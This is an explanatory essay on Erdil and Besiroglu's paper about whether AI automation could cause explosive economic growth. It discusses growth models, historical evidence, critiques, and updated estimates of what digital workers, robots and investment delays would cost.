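# Erdil and Besiroglu on explosive economic growth from AI automation

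## What the paper asks and the economics it uses

In the research paper *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu ask whether world economic growth would speed up about tenfold, a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, if AI could do most or all of the work that people now do. They wrote it at Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. The paper is dated July 2023, appeared online that September, and was revised in July 2024. By April 2025 both had left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work.

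Erdil and Besiroglu describe three ways AI could produce explosive growth: by restoring increasing returns to scale, by letting a workforce of AI systems expand very fast, and by raising output steeply in a short burst as AI takes over many tasks. They also consider nine objections and estimate the chance that each would prevent explosive growth.

Economists had been working on the question for two decades. Robin Hanson's *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (2001) used a simple growth model to show that machines able to do most jobs could raise growth rates tenfold or more. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones's *Artificial intelligence and economic growth* (2018) showed how tasks that are essential but hard to improve can hold back an economy, however productive its other parts become. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020)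 surveyed the models and showed that the outcome depends heavily on how well machines can replace labor in producing goods and in research. Tom Davidson's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* (2021) argued that growth of 30% a year this century was a serious possibility, because several standard models imply it once AI can replace workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu set out to build on Davidson's report, the closest predecessor to their paper. They use the same 30% threshold, and Open Philanthropy, the funder that published Davidson's report, also supported their project. They wanted to add numbers, so they ask how severe a bottleneck would have to be to keep growth from speeding up much, rather than assuming that any bottleneck would.

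### The 30% threshold

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as occurring in any year when real gross world product (GWP) exceeds 130% of its highest earlier annual value. Real GWP is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Comparing it with the earlier peak excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut output by 40% and the economy then grew by 50% in a year, output would still be only 90% of its old peak, so that year would not count.

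Current growth is far below this. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, projects world growth of 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for each of the next two years, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The International Monetary Fund's October figures were similar, at 3.5% for 2025 and a forecast of 3.1% for 2026, as reported in Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026). The OECD also thinks that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it is used more widely. That estimate starts from current adoption, with fewer than one person in ten using AI every day. Erdil and Besiroglu's claim concerns AI that could take over most jobs, so the OECD's small estimate is not evidence against it.

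The argument repeatedly uses the fact that output growing by 30% a year takes ln G / ln 1.3 years to rise by a factor of G.

| Rise in output | Years at 30% growth | Years at 3.2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.6 | 22 |
| 8-fold | 7.9 | 66 |
| 100-fold | 17.6 | 146 |
| 10,000-fold | 35 | 292 |

The middle column can be used to test whether a rise in output must include an explosive year. Suppose AI eventually makes the world 100 times richer and growth then returns to normal. Economists call such a one-time rise a level effect, as opposed to a lasting rise in the growth rate. If the rise takes less than 17.6 years, growth must clear the threshold in at least one of those years. A longer rise includes no such year if it is spread evenly, but an uneven one still could, because the definition requires only one.

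### Inputs, returns to scale and substitution

Growth models start from a production function, a formula that gives total output from the inputs that go into it, such as workers, machines, buildings and the state of technology. An input is accumulable if people can get more of it by reinvesting output. A manufacturer, for example, can spend this year's profits on machines that help make next year's. Human labor is not accumulable, because a richer economy can train its workers better and give them better tools, but it cannot turn its output into more workers.

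Labor is unusual because production depends on it heavily and spending cannot increase it. Land is not strictly accumulable either, but production depends on it less. The other inputs of comparable weight to labor, including capital, computing power and energy, all grow with investment. As a result, without automation, the rate of population growth limits economic growth, according to *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's plain-language summary of the paper.

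In one of the paper's formulas, output is proportional to L^0.7 × K^0.3, where L is labor and K is capital. Doubling both doubles output, but doubling capital alone multiplies it by 2^0.3, an increase of only about 23%. Investors who keep adding machines to a fixed workforce therefore get less and less for their money. An AI system that could do a person's job would change this, because investors could buy more labor the way they buy more machines.

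Returns to scale describe how output changes when every input grows by the same proportion. Under constant returns, doubling every input doubles output, because a second identical factory with an identical workforce will make as much as the first. Under increasing returns, output more than doubles, usually because of ideas. Someone has to invent a better production process only once, and then both factories can use it. Under decreasing returns, output less than doubles, which can happen when, for instance, both factories must share a scarce piece of land.

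The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task or input makes up for less of another. Consider a construction firm with two equally important tasks, drawing plans (A) and building (B). A standard formula for its output is

Y = (½A^ρ + ½B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The substitution parameter ρ is σ rewritten in a form that suits the formula. When σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes the square root of A × B. Suppose both tasks start at 1, so that output is also 1, and AI then multiplies the planning while the building work stays the same.

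| σ | ρ | Output with 10 times the planning | With 100 times | With unlimited planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | unlimited |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited |
| 1/2 | −1 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1/3 | −2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling, and the first tenfold increase in planning brings the firm most of the way to it. Further planning adds almost nothing. The firm can still raise the ceiling by moving its former planners to building work. With σ = 1/2, doubling the building work raises the maximum from 2 to 4. Across a whole economy, economists call this the Baumol effect, in which sectors whose productivity rises slowly come to dominate spending and so hold down overall growth. Several of the nine objections depend on σ and on how many tasks AI would leave undone.

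### Would the statistics show it?

Because the definition refers to measured output, one objection is that AI might transform the economy while official growth figures stayed well below 30%. Statistical agencies are slow to include new kinds of product (electric vehicles took years to show up properly), may sample too rarely to catch a short burst of growth, and adjust imperfectly for quality. Something similar happened with computers, whose contribution to productivity looked meager for years, partly because of measurement problems.

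Erdil and Besiroglu answer with evidence on revisions. Agencies publish a quick estimate of GDP (a country's output) and correct it as fuller data come in. If the quick estimates systematically missed growth, the corrections would tend to go upward. Studies of the G7 countries and of the United States find no such tendency. One, by Dennis Fixler, Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Bruce Grimm, covered six comprehensive revisions of the American accounts between 1985 and 2009 and found little correlation between the size of the revisions and the preliminary estimates.

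This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a revision compares an agency's early figure with its later one and would not reveal a fault common to both, such as a failure to count improvements in quality. The data also come from economies growing by a few percent a year. Two other replies seem stronger. If an economy grew by 30% a year, people would have both the money and the motive to measure it better. The definition already assumes agencies that measure at least as well as today's, so a collapse in the quality of statistics would not count as an absence of explosive growth.

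Another version of the objection concerns things people value but do not pay for, such as Wikipedia or internet search. GDP mostly leaves them out, and an AI economy might produce many more of them. Leonard Nakamura, Jon Samuels and Rachel Soloveichik calculated in 2017 that counting free online content would have added about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%. Other researchers estimate tenths of a percentage point. Erdil and Besiroglu take one-tenth of measured growth as a rough upper limit. An omission of about that size would turn true growth of 33% into measured growth of 30%, which would hardly change the threshold, but nobody knows whether the proportion would stay so small in an economy full of AI.

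Erdil and Besiroglu think measurement error is "unlikely" to hide explosive growth. They are even less worried that this would matter, because they care about gross world product (GWP) only as a proxy for economic transformation. They do accept that errors of unknown direction should make everyone less sure whether the figures will show explosive growth, including people who are confident that it will or will not happen.

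### The odds

Erdil and Besiroglu use words such as "unlikely" for fixed ranges of probability. "About as likely as not" means 33–66%, "unlikely" means 10–33%, "very unlikely" means 1–10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means below 1%. The ranges are wide, so an objection they call unlikely to block explosive growth may still have nearly a one-in-three chance of doing so.

Their overall estimate is less clear because they state it in different ways. In the introduction, they put the odds of both widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth by the end of this century at "about even". In the discussion, as revised in 2024, they call explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" if near-complete automation arrives. In the 2023 version of that sentence, they called explosive growth "plausible", with or without that condition. Epoch AI's summary gives the odds as "slightly better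 than even".

The difference between the conditional and joint probabilities matters. If near-complete automation has a 70% chance of arriving this century, and explosive growth follows half the time, the chance of both is 35%. With a conditional probability of 50%, the chance of both could reach 50% only if automation were certain. Even with a conditional probability of 66%, the top of the band, automation would need a probability of about 76%. Erdil and Besiroglu think automation this century is plausible, but they refer readers elsewhere for that case, so their arguments support only the conditional figure.

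Erdil and Besiroglu consider any probability of explosive growth below 20% unreasonably low if AI can do most or all tasks in the economy. They also warn against high confidence that explosive growth will happen, because the prediction applies growth models well outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

Erdil and Besiroglu admit in their introduction that they searched harder for reasons against explosive growth than for reasons in favor, so their long list of objections may give the impression that the idea has more ways to fail than to succeed. They also say that they had grown more sympathetic to the idea, probably more so than most economists, and dealt with some of the objections briefly as a result.

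### Their position in April 2025

In April 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who disclosed an investment in Mechanize. They still expected explosive growth, but not soon. Erdil expected AI that could do everything a remote worker does to arrive around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it somewhat earlier.

Besiroglu reasoned from the growth in computing power. Over roughly a decade, developers had increased the computing used to train the largest models by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and a major new ability (playing complex games, using language, reasoning) had arrived about once every three orders of magnitude. Besiroglu saw room for perhaps three or four more before data centers, chip factories and power supply took up a sizable share of world output. Several abilities still seemed to be missing, including staying coherent over very long tasks, so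 Besiroglu doubted that the economy could sustain enough scaling to reach them quickly.

Both also rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that improve AI set off a runaway rise in capability. Besiroglu compared the term to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and the growth of cities. Erdil made a similar point with Edison's light bulb. The idea was simple, but finding a filament that worked took a lot of experimentation, and people couldn't use the bulb until someone had built power plants and run lines to their houses. On this view, explosive growth comes from building out factories, infrastructure and AI systems together, with research as one part of it. Epoch AI's summary, by contrast, presents AI's contribution to scientific discovery as the strongest argument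 for explosive growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu expected the growth to begin in some countries before others and eventually to reach most of the world. They saw regulation as the main obstacle. Patel asked what would persuade them that AI was much closer than they thought. Besiroglu named an AI system that could finish a newly released video game it had never seen, and annual OpenAI revenue of around $500 billion, though $100 billion would not have changed his view much.

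## Increasing returns and the long acceleration of economic growth

Erdil and Besiroglu's first mechanism is a feedback loop. If AI can do people's work, an economy can spend part of its output on digital workers (AI systems that each do one person's job, plus the hardware they run on). Some of these workers make goods and others do research. A new idea from that research can make every worker and machine more productive, so output rises by a larger proportion than the inputs did. That leaves proportionally more to spend on the next round of workers and research.

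### The condition for accelerating growth

Erdil and Besiroglu describe the loop with two equations. The first gives output:

Y = A × K^β

Here Y is output, A is productivity (the state of ideas) and K is everything that investment can add to, which now includes digital workers. The exponent β gives the returns to K, so that doubling K multiplies output by 2^β. The second equation describes how ideas accumulate:

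(1/A) × dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of productivity, and I is investment in research. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The larger φ is, the faster ideas get harder to find. Economists call this kind of model semi-endogenous because new ideas drive growth, but lasting growth requires research effort to keep increasing.

Suppose a country doubles its research spending, relative to its old path, and keeps it doubled. Productivity grows faster for a while, but each advance makes the next one harder, and growth eventually falls back to its old rate. By then productivity is higher than it would have been by a factor of 2^(λ/φ). In the long run, then, 1% more research adds λ/φ percent to output, and 1% more K adds β percent. If the two together exceed 1, output rises by a larger percentage than the investment behind it. The condition for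 increasing returns is therefore

λ/φ + β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take their estimate of λ/φ, about 0.32 for the American economy, from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling research eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If β is 1, doubling everything multiplies output by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. At the break-even value of β, 0.68, doubling K multiplies output by only 1.6, and the productivity gain brings the total to 2.

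There are good reasons to expect β to be higher than 0.68. If investment can supply everything a second identical factory needs, returns are constant and β is 1. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite studies that estimate returns to scale well above 0.68. When labor can't be accumulated, β is nearer to 0.3. Adding the full 0.32 from research brings the sum to about 0.62, which is too low for the feedback loop to sustain itself.

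The result depends on how ideas enter the first equation, where A multiplies everything else, so machines can increase faster than ideas and still be useful. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a more general case in which ideas and other inputs may have to grow in fixed proportion. In that case, they can prove the result only if λ/φ exceeds 0.5, and 0.32 is too low.

### How fast growth would accelerate

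Growth that meets the condition is hyperbolic, meaning that its rate rises with the size of the economy and output in the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. Erdil and Besiroglu do not work out how long this would take, so the figures below are a new calculation from a formula in their appendix. They use β = 1, λ = 1 and φ ≈ 3.1, which together match the estimate of 0.32. With these values, the growth rate varies as Y^(1/4.1).

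| Growth rate | Output, compared with the start | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | 0 |
| 6% | 17 times | 69 |
| 12% | 300 times | 103 |
| 30% | 13,000 times | 124 |
| infinite | infinite | 137 |

Output has to rise about 17-fold for the growth rate to double, so most of the time before the equation diverges passes while growth is still slow. These are also favorable assumptions. The equation takes 185 years to diverge with β at 0.9 and about 1,700 years with β at 0.7, just above the threshold, so an economy can have increasing returns and still grow at an ordinary pace for centuries.

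On its own, this mechanism accelerates growth too slowly to make it explosive this century unless growth starts from a higher rate. Starting at 10%, growth would reach 30% in about 27 years under the same equation. Whether growth could jump to about 10% when AI arrives depends mainly on how cheap digital workers are.

### The historical case

Erdil and Besiroglu regard the mechanism as a relatively strong argument partly because the same kind of model explains a good deal of economic history. For most of history, people lived close to subsistence. When output rose, population grew more than incomes did, and more people had more ideas. Michael Kremer set out this account in 1993. Labor was in effect accumulable, because extra output led to more workers. That stopped when birth rates fell in richer countries, and AI would restore the link between output and labor in a different way.

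Erdil and Besiroglu list three predictions of the theory. Growth should speed up as long as technology limits population size, as Kremer argued it did. It should stop speeding up once population growth slows, which fits the second half of the 20th century. And the fastest long-run growth an economy achieves should be about equal to the fastest population growth, or roughly 3% a year.

The third prediction is less accurate than it looks. Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix puts economic growth at about 1.5 times population growth. But in their model, capital and output must eventually grow at the same rate, which is 2.4 times population growth with the values they choose. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year, so the ceiling would be about 5% rather than 3%, which is still the right order of magnitude but not a close match.

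A hyperbolic curve can fit the past well and still fail badly as a forecast. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population since the birth of Jesus. Extended forward, it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020, so the curve was wrong decades before that date.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, did a more careful version for Open Philanthropy. He used gross world product instead of population, starting from 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each. He also allowed for random shocks, such as plagues or wars, whose effects carry forward. When fitted to the whole series, his model diverges in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years.

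Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops being accurate at some point, perhaps because people take time to adopt real innovations. He tested the model by fitting it to the data up to each date and comparing its predictions with the next figure. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predicted range, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also unusually high, while those since 1990 were unusually low. His trend line implies growth of about 6% in 2019, but actual growth had averaged under 4% since 2000. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise puts growth over the last half-century far below the long-run trend.

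### Doubts about the long trend

The early figures may be too poor to show any trend. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also found little sign of steady acceleration before the Industrial Revolution in archaeological data, including radiocarbon series. In his view, a single jump in growth around that time fits the evidence at least as well. Kremer's model may not imply hyperbolic growth if one of its key parameters is estimated from newer data.

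Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted much of the criticism of the data in his reply to Garfinkel. A 1.5-fold error in the population estimate for AD 1 would be enough to erase the apparent speed-up between the ancient and medieval periods. But he thought this removed only one piece of evidence. The figures since 1500 are better and show continuous acceleration. The rival account, with separate eras of steady growth, needs more parameters and fits those centuries badly.

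Roodman himself replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in direct proportion to the size of the economy. The equation still diverges if the growth rate rises more slowly, and Roodman estimates that it varies as output to the power 0.55. That is much steeper than the power of 0.24 in the calculation above, so the long historical record, if it can be trusted, shows faster acceleration than modern research data imply. Roodman agreed that growth may have come in jumps and that the jumps could all be in the past. He added that this view is not necessarily more reassuring, because Robin Hanson had extrapolated from past jumps to a future economy that doubles in days or weeks.

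In *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls the historical record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration, which seems about right. The evidence for the loop comes mostly from the last five centuries, which include only one major acceleration.

Economists such as Douglass North and Daron Acemoglu explain that speed-up differently, treating institutions (property rights, courts, limits on rulers) as the deeper cause of growth. If they are right, adding workers might raise growth much less than the equations imply. Erdil and Besiroglu give this explanation some weight but still find the basic argument persuasive.

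They also use history against themselves. Growth has risen about thirtyfold since the early agricultural era, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, and over that range one serious bottleneck appeared, when population stopped keeping up with output. They apply a version of Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. The chance of another bottleneck before growth rises a further tenfold is then

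1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%

The 40% estimate is imprecise because it rests on only one past bottleneck. Counting two would raise it to 64% under the same rule. Erdil and Besiroglu treat 40% as a starting point and lower it to "unlikely", or 10–33%, because the threshold of 0.68 leaves a wide margin and because the number of digital workers could grow quickly even without increasing returns. Still, the theory's main historical success was explaining a slowdown that began when one input stopped growing with output, so it would be odd to assume that no other input, such as land or energy, could cause a similar slowdown. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up to his simulation, the explosion turned into a collapse.

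### If research is harder than expected

A low λ/φ would break the loop, and the 0.32 estimate comes from a period of human research in one country. Samuel Hammond makes the fullest version of this criticism in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years, and expects the return of 0.32 to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough.

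In the second equation, research productivity falls as A rises even when λ and φ stay constant, so the halving alone does not show that the return is falling. The 0.32 figure estimates how strongly productivity falls as A rises. Hammond's argument requires this decline to become steeper than it has been, which might happen, since nobody has tested the equation with millions of AI researchers. If λ/φ fell to 0.1, β would have to exceed 0.9 for growth to accelerate. If λ/φ fell to zero and β were 1, growth would settle at a constant rate, which could still be high if digital workers were cheap.

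Hammond also objects that a tiny change in β can switch such models between ordinary growth and infinite output. The objection is fair for infinite output but matters less for growth of 30% a year, because economies slightly above and slightly below the threshold would look almost the same for a century. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition also covers a wide range of β, whereas the simplest models need it to be exactly 1.

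He also argues that returns that increase within a firm may not increase across the economy. A pizzeria might have increasing returns, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and some ideas for making pizza do not help with hamburgers. This would be a serious problem if the 0.32 came from individual firms, but it is an estimate for the whole American economy. Research might still spread over more products as the economy grew, and so bring a smaller return.

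Hammond's own forecast is closer to Erdil and Besiroglu's than this suggests. He thinks technology and institutions set living standards in the long run, and he notes that migrants to the United States from poor countries quickly close 40% or more of the wage gap with natives, even though they bring the same skills they had at home. He expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, for a limited time. He struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year, but Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth requires only one such year.

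Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "very unlikely" that the difficulty of research will block explosive growth, though they admit to having little evidence on how returns to research will change. Their estimate relies on the second mechanism, in which the AI workforce grows fast enough to sustain explosive growth even if ideas stagnate. The objection becomes much stronger if digital workers turn out to be expensive.

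### Electricity, computers and other precedents

Electricity, cars, airplanes and computers changed daily life, but output per person in the United States kept growing at around 2% a year. Someone who knew only this record would think any new technology unlikely to speed up growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the argument holds for technologies in general. They would not expect explosive growth from fusion power, for instance, however cheap it became. AI that can replace workers is different because it would make labor accumulable, which no earlier technology came close to doing. In nearly every standard growth model, that change has at least a substantial chance of causing explosive growth. They therefore rate this objection, too, as "very unlikely" to hold.

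The reply works only for AI that can do most or all jobs. A system that did a third of them would be more like the computer, and the record of ordinary growth would be a good guide to its effects. Past technologies took over many tasks without causing explosive growth, so the tasks that AI leaves to people are important.

### Several kinds of research

Erdil and Besiroglu treat research as one activity with one rate of return. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, divide it into linked sectors. Better chips make AI cheaper to run, better software makes it more capable, and both help with research in every other sector. Higher output also funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

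The lead author, Tom Davidson, also wrote the 2021 report that Erdil and Besiroglu built on. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the threshold at 13% of tasks, if AI takes over the same share in every sector. At 8%, steady growth would double. Under Erdil and Besiroglu's equations with a single kind of research, AI would have to do about 69% of tasks in both production and research (again a new calculation, using an exponent of 0.3 for capital and assuming no bottlenecks between tasks). Much of the difference comes from computer hardware, where the difficulty of finding new ideas has grown much more slowly than elsewhere. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in final goods production.

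In the most striking simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. Like the 13% threshold, this result assumes that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work without limit. They do not believe this is true of the real economy, where they think bottlenecks are important, and they cite work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti on how bottlenecks make each additional AI worker add less. They find that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. They also warn that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to diverge, so growth should not be expected to take off at 13%.

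The six-year result also assumes full automation of software research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, and allows for tasks that AI cannot yet do. In that case, both the share of research tasks AI can perform and the amount of research each chip delivers on those tasks must improve fast enough. For each, a return above 1 means that every doubling of cumulative research more than doubles that quantity.

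Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second. The second is more comparable to Bloom and colleagues' 0.32, which suggests that returns to ideas for making AI more efficient are about three times as high as returns to ideas in the economy at large. But 1.07 is barely above the level needed for acceleration to sustain itself, and its 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52. Acceleration sustained itself in 49% of his simulations. It did so in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten. His model also includes only the computing that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of computing for their experiments could still stop the acceleration.

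## How fast a stock of digital workers could grow

The second mechanism needs no new ideas. It starts from the formula

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where L is labor, K is other capital and A (productivity) stays fixed. L counts people and digital workers together, so once a digital worker can do a person's job, savings can buy L as well as K. Erdil and Besiroglu write s for the savings rate, the share of output that goes into investment. The cost of one digital worker is c. Doubling both inputs doubles output and therefore doubles the savings available for the next round, so growth settles at a steady rate instead of accelerating.

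They set A from the American economy, which had about 180 million workers and output of $20 trillion in 2019. If the country saved 20% of that and spent it all on digital workers at $15,000 each, it would add 267 million in a year, more than its entire human workforce. By the formula, output would rise about 89% (a new calculation). That pace could not last, because the new workers would soon run short of buildings and tools. In the long run, the best split puts 70% of investment into digital workers, and growth before depreciation is

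growth rate ≈ 1,262 × s / c^0.7

This reaches 30% a year when c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000.

Trammell and Korinek reach a similar, more general result in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025). Once machines can produce more machines without human help, growth speeds up dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, and its rate depends mainly on how many copies of itself a machine can make each year. Workers' share of income falls towards zero, though wages could rise or fall. Automating only research has a smaller effect in their framework. With Bloom and colleagues' estimate of returns to research, it produces a temporary burst of growth, then raises long-run productivity growth from a third to half of the population growth rate.

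### What a digital worker costs

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith's best guess is that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second (FLOP/s), or about 3 × 10^22 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that a dollar bought about 2 × 10^18 operations at 2023 chip prices, so they put the cost of a digital worker at $15,000. That is a tenth of $150,000, and s^(10/7) equals a tenth when the savings rate s is about 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country.

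The example depends heavily on its inputs. If chips and other capital lose 30% of their value each year, investment has to add 60% a year for the stock to grow by 30%. The required savings rate then doubles to 40%, which some East Asian economies have reached. At the high end of Carlsmith's estimates, 10^16 FLOP/s, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced.

The $15,000 figure is roughly the cost of a digital worker for one year, but the growth equation requires the price of adding a worker to the stock. The figure comes from a footnote that adds $30,000 for an H100 chip to $30,000 for three years of energy, then divides the total by all the operations the chip performs in those three years. The chip performs about 5 × 10^22 operations a year, so one worker needs 0.6 of a chip, which costs $36,000 including three years of energy. At that price, the required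 savings rate s is about 37%. A three-year chip life is also hard to reconcile with the assumption of negligible depreciation. If a third of the digital workforce wears out each year, the required savings rate rises to about 65%. These corrections and the updated figures below are new calculations.

In 2026 the comparable product is NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, which holds 72 chips and costs about $7.8 million, according to Morgan Stanley estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. NVIDIA rates each chip at 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision used in the footnote. At 40% of that speed, a chip could run seven digital workers and a rack could run 504, so the hardware costs about $15,500 per worker. Buildings, cooling and power equipment add about $5,000 per worker, if each chip needs 2.5 kilowatts and these items cost $14 billion per gigawatt, as Epoch AI estimates. Electricity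 costs about $260 per worker per year.

| Case | Cost per digital worker | Savings rate needed | With 30% depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's example | $15,000 | 20% | 40% |
| The same, brain at 10^16 FLOP/s | $150,000 | 100% | impossible |
| 2023 cost as a purchase price | $36,000 | 37% | 74% |
| 2026 hardware | $20,500 | 25% | 50% |
| The same, brain at 10^16 FLOP/s | $205,000 | impossible | impossible |

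Three years of chip improvements have therefore offset most of the error in the original figure. The improvement is larger than the table shows, because the footnote used a peak speed that the H100 reaches only when it can skip many multiplications by zero. Without that shortcut, the 2023 cost would be about $72,000.

Costs will probably keep falling. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. Part of the long-run gain came from less precise arithmetic, and Epoch AI warns in *What you need to know about AI chips* that little more can be gained that way. Even at the slower pace, $205,000 would fall to about $13,000 in ten years, and a savings rate of 18% would be enough, so the high estimate for the brain would delay explosive growth without ruling it out. Better software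 could lower the cost further, and developers can copy their best system as often as they like. A digital worker can also run 168 hours a week, which the formula ignores.

The main risk to the calculation is that it assumes chip prices stay fixed however many chips people buy. With savings at 20%, the economy would spend 14% of its output on digital workers. AI companies' capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 1% of world output. Even at that level, memory is scarce enough to make up a quarter of the cost of a Vera Rubin rack. Nobody knows what chips would cost if this spending rose fourteenfold.

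The running costs of current AI agents are a limited guide to the cost of digital workers. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that capacity for running agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, compared with 2.6 for raw computing. This suggests that counting operations, as the table does, misses much of what determines the cost, including memory and the links between chips. But the cost of a fixed task does not give the cost of a whole job, because harder work takes more steps. NVIDIA says that agents use up to 15 times as many tokens (pieces of text) as other AI applications. Nor can the cost of a digital plumber be estimated from the cost of an agent that writes code.

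### Robots

Erdil and Besiroglu's cost estimate for a digital worker covers only thinking. They cite a 2015 figure of about $100,000 for an industrial spot-welding robot, but leave it out of the estimate because robot prices could fall a lot as production expands.

If one digital worker in three needed a $100,000 robot, the average cost per worker at 2026 hardware prices would be about $54,000, and the required savings rate would rise from 25% to 49%. If robots cost $20,000, the rate would be only 30%. Robots could therefore easily matter more than chips, and they also wear out. Erdil and Besiroglu list the cost of robots among the open questions most likely to change their view.

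### More workers and richer people

Doubling the world's population might eventually double output, but without faster technological progress the average person would be no richer. Unlike extra people, digital workers probably would not have their consumption counted in official statistics, so the additional output would have to reach the existing population as better or more plentiful goods. That may be harder than supplying more people with the same goods.

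Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this objection. They think it would make explosive growth significantly harder if AI could not also speed up research. But they reply that incomes already vary enormously within countries, so giving everyone the living standard of the richest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude without any new technology.

This is persuasive for houses, travel, medical care and personal services, where the rich mostly buy more of other people's work. It is less persuasive for things in fixed supply, such as apartments overlooking Central Park. The objection would also take time to matter, because gross world product includes investment. Building chips, robots and power stations very quickly would produce high growth well before consumers ran out of things to want.

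### Investment delays

The basic model turns savings into working capital immediately. In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu let actual investment adjust gradually to changes in savings. If g is the growth rate without delays and T is the typical delay in years, growth becomes

(√(1 + 4gT) − 1) / (2T)

When the delay T equals 1/g, where g is the growth rate the simple model predicts, growth falls to about 62% of that prediction. A delay of 3.3 years, for example, would reduce growth from 30% to 18.5% a year.

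They conclude that they can ignore this effect because the other numbers are much more uncertain. But growth in their example only just reaches the 30% threshold, so any delay takes it below. A one-year delay reduces growth to 24% and a two-year delay to 21%. To get back to 30% growth, savings would have to be 30% or 60% higher. At 2026 hardware prices, that means a savings rate of 32% or 40% instead of 25%, even with no depreciation.

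Some of the relevant capital gets built quickly. The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Quartz (2026) reports a 12-month target for xAI's Colossus 2 to reach a gigawatt. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

It is harder for the entire capital stock to grow like this. Chip production expands only as fast as its slowest supplier, and in 2025 demand for memory pushed up the prices of phones, cars and game consoles. While the AI sector is small, it can grow by drawing resources from the rest of the economy, which the economy as a whole cannot do. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% once. Explosive growth would require twice that peak rate, with AI helping to build the factories. Trammell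 and Korinek looked for early signs of a takeoff in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment and found little evidence of one.

### Land, energy and physical law

Erdil and Besiroglu think it "unlikely" that shortages of land, energy or capital will block explosive growth. They note that cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, and round this to room for a 100-fold expansion. They estimate that energy use could grow about 1,000-fold, by comparing human use with the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

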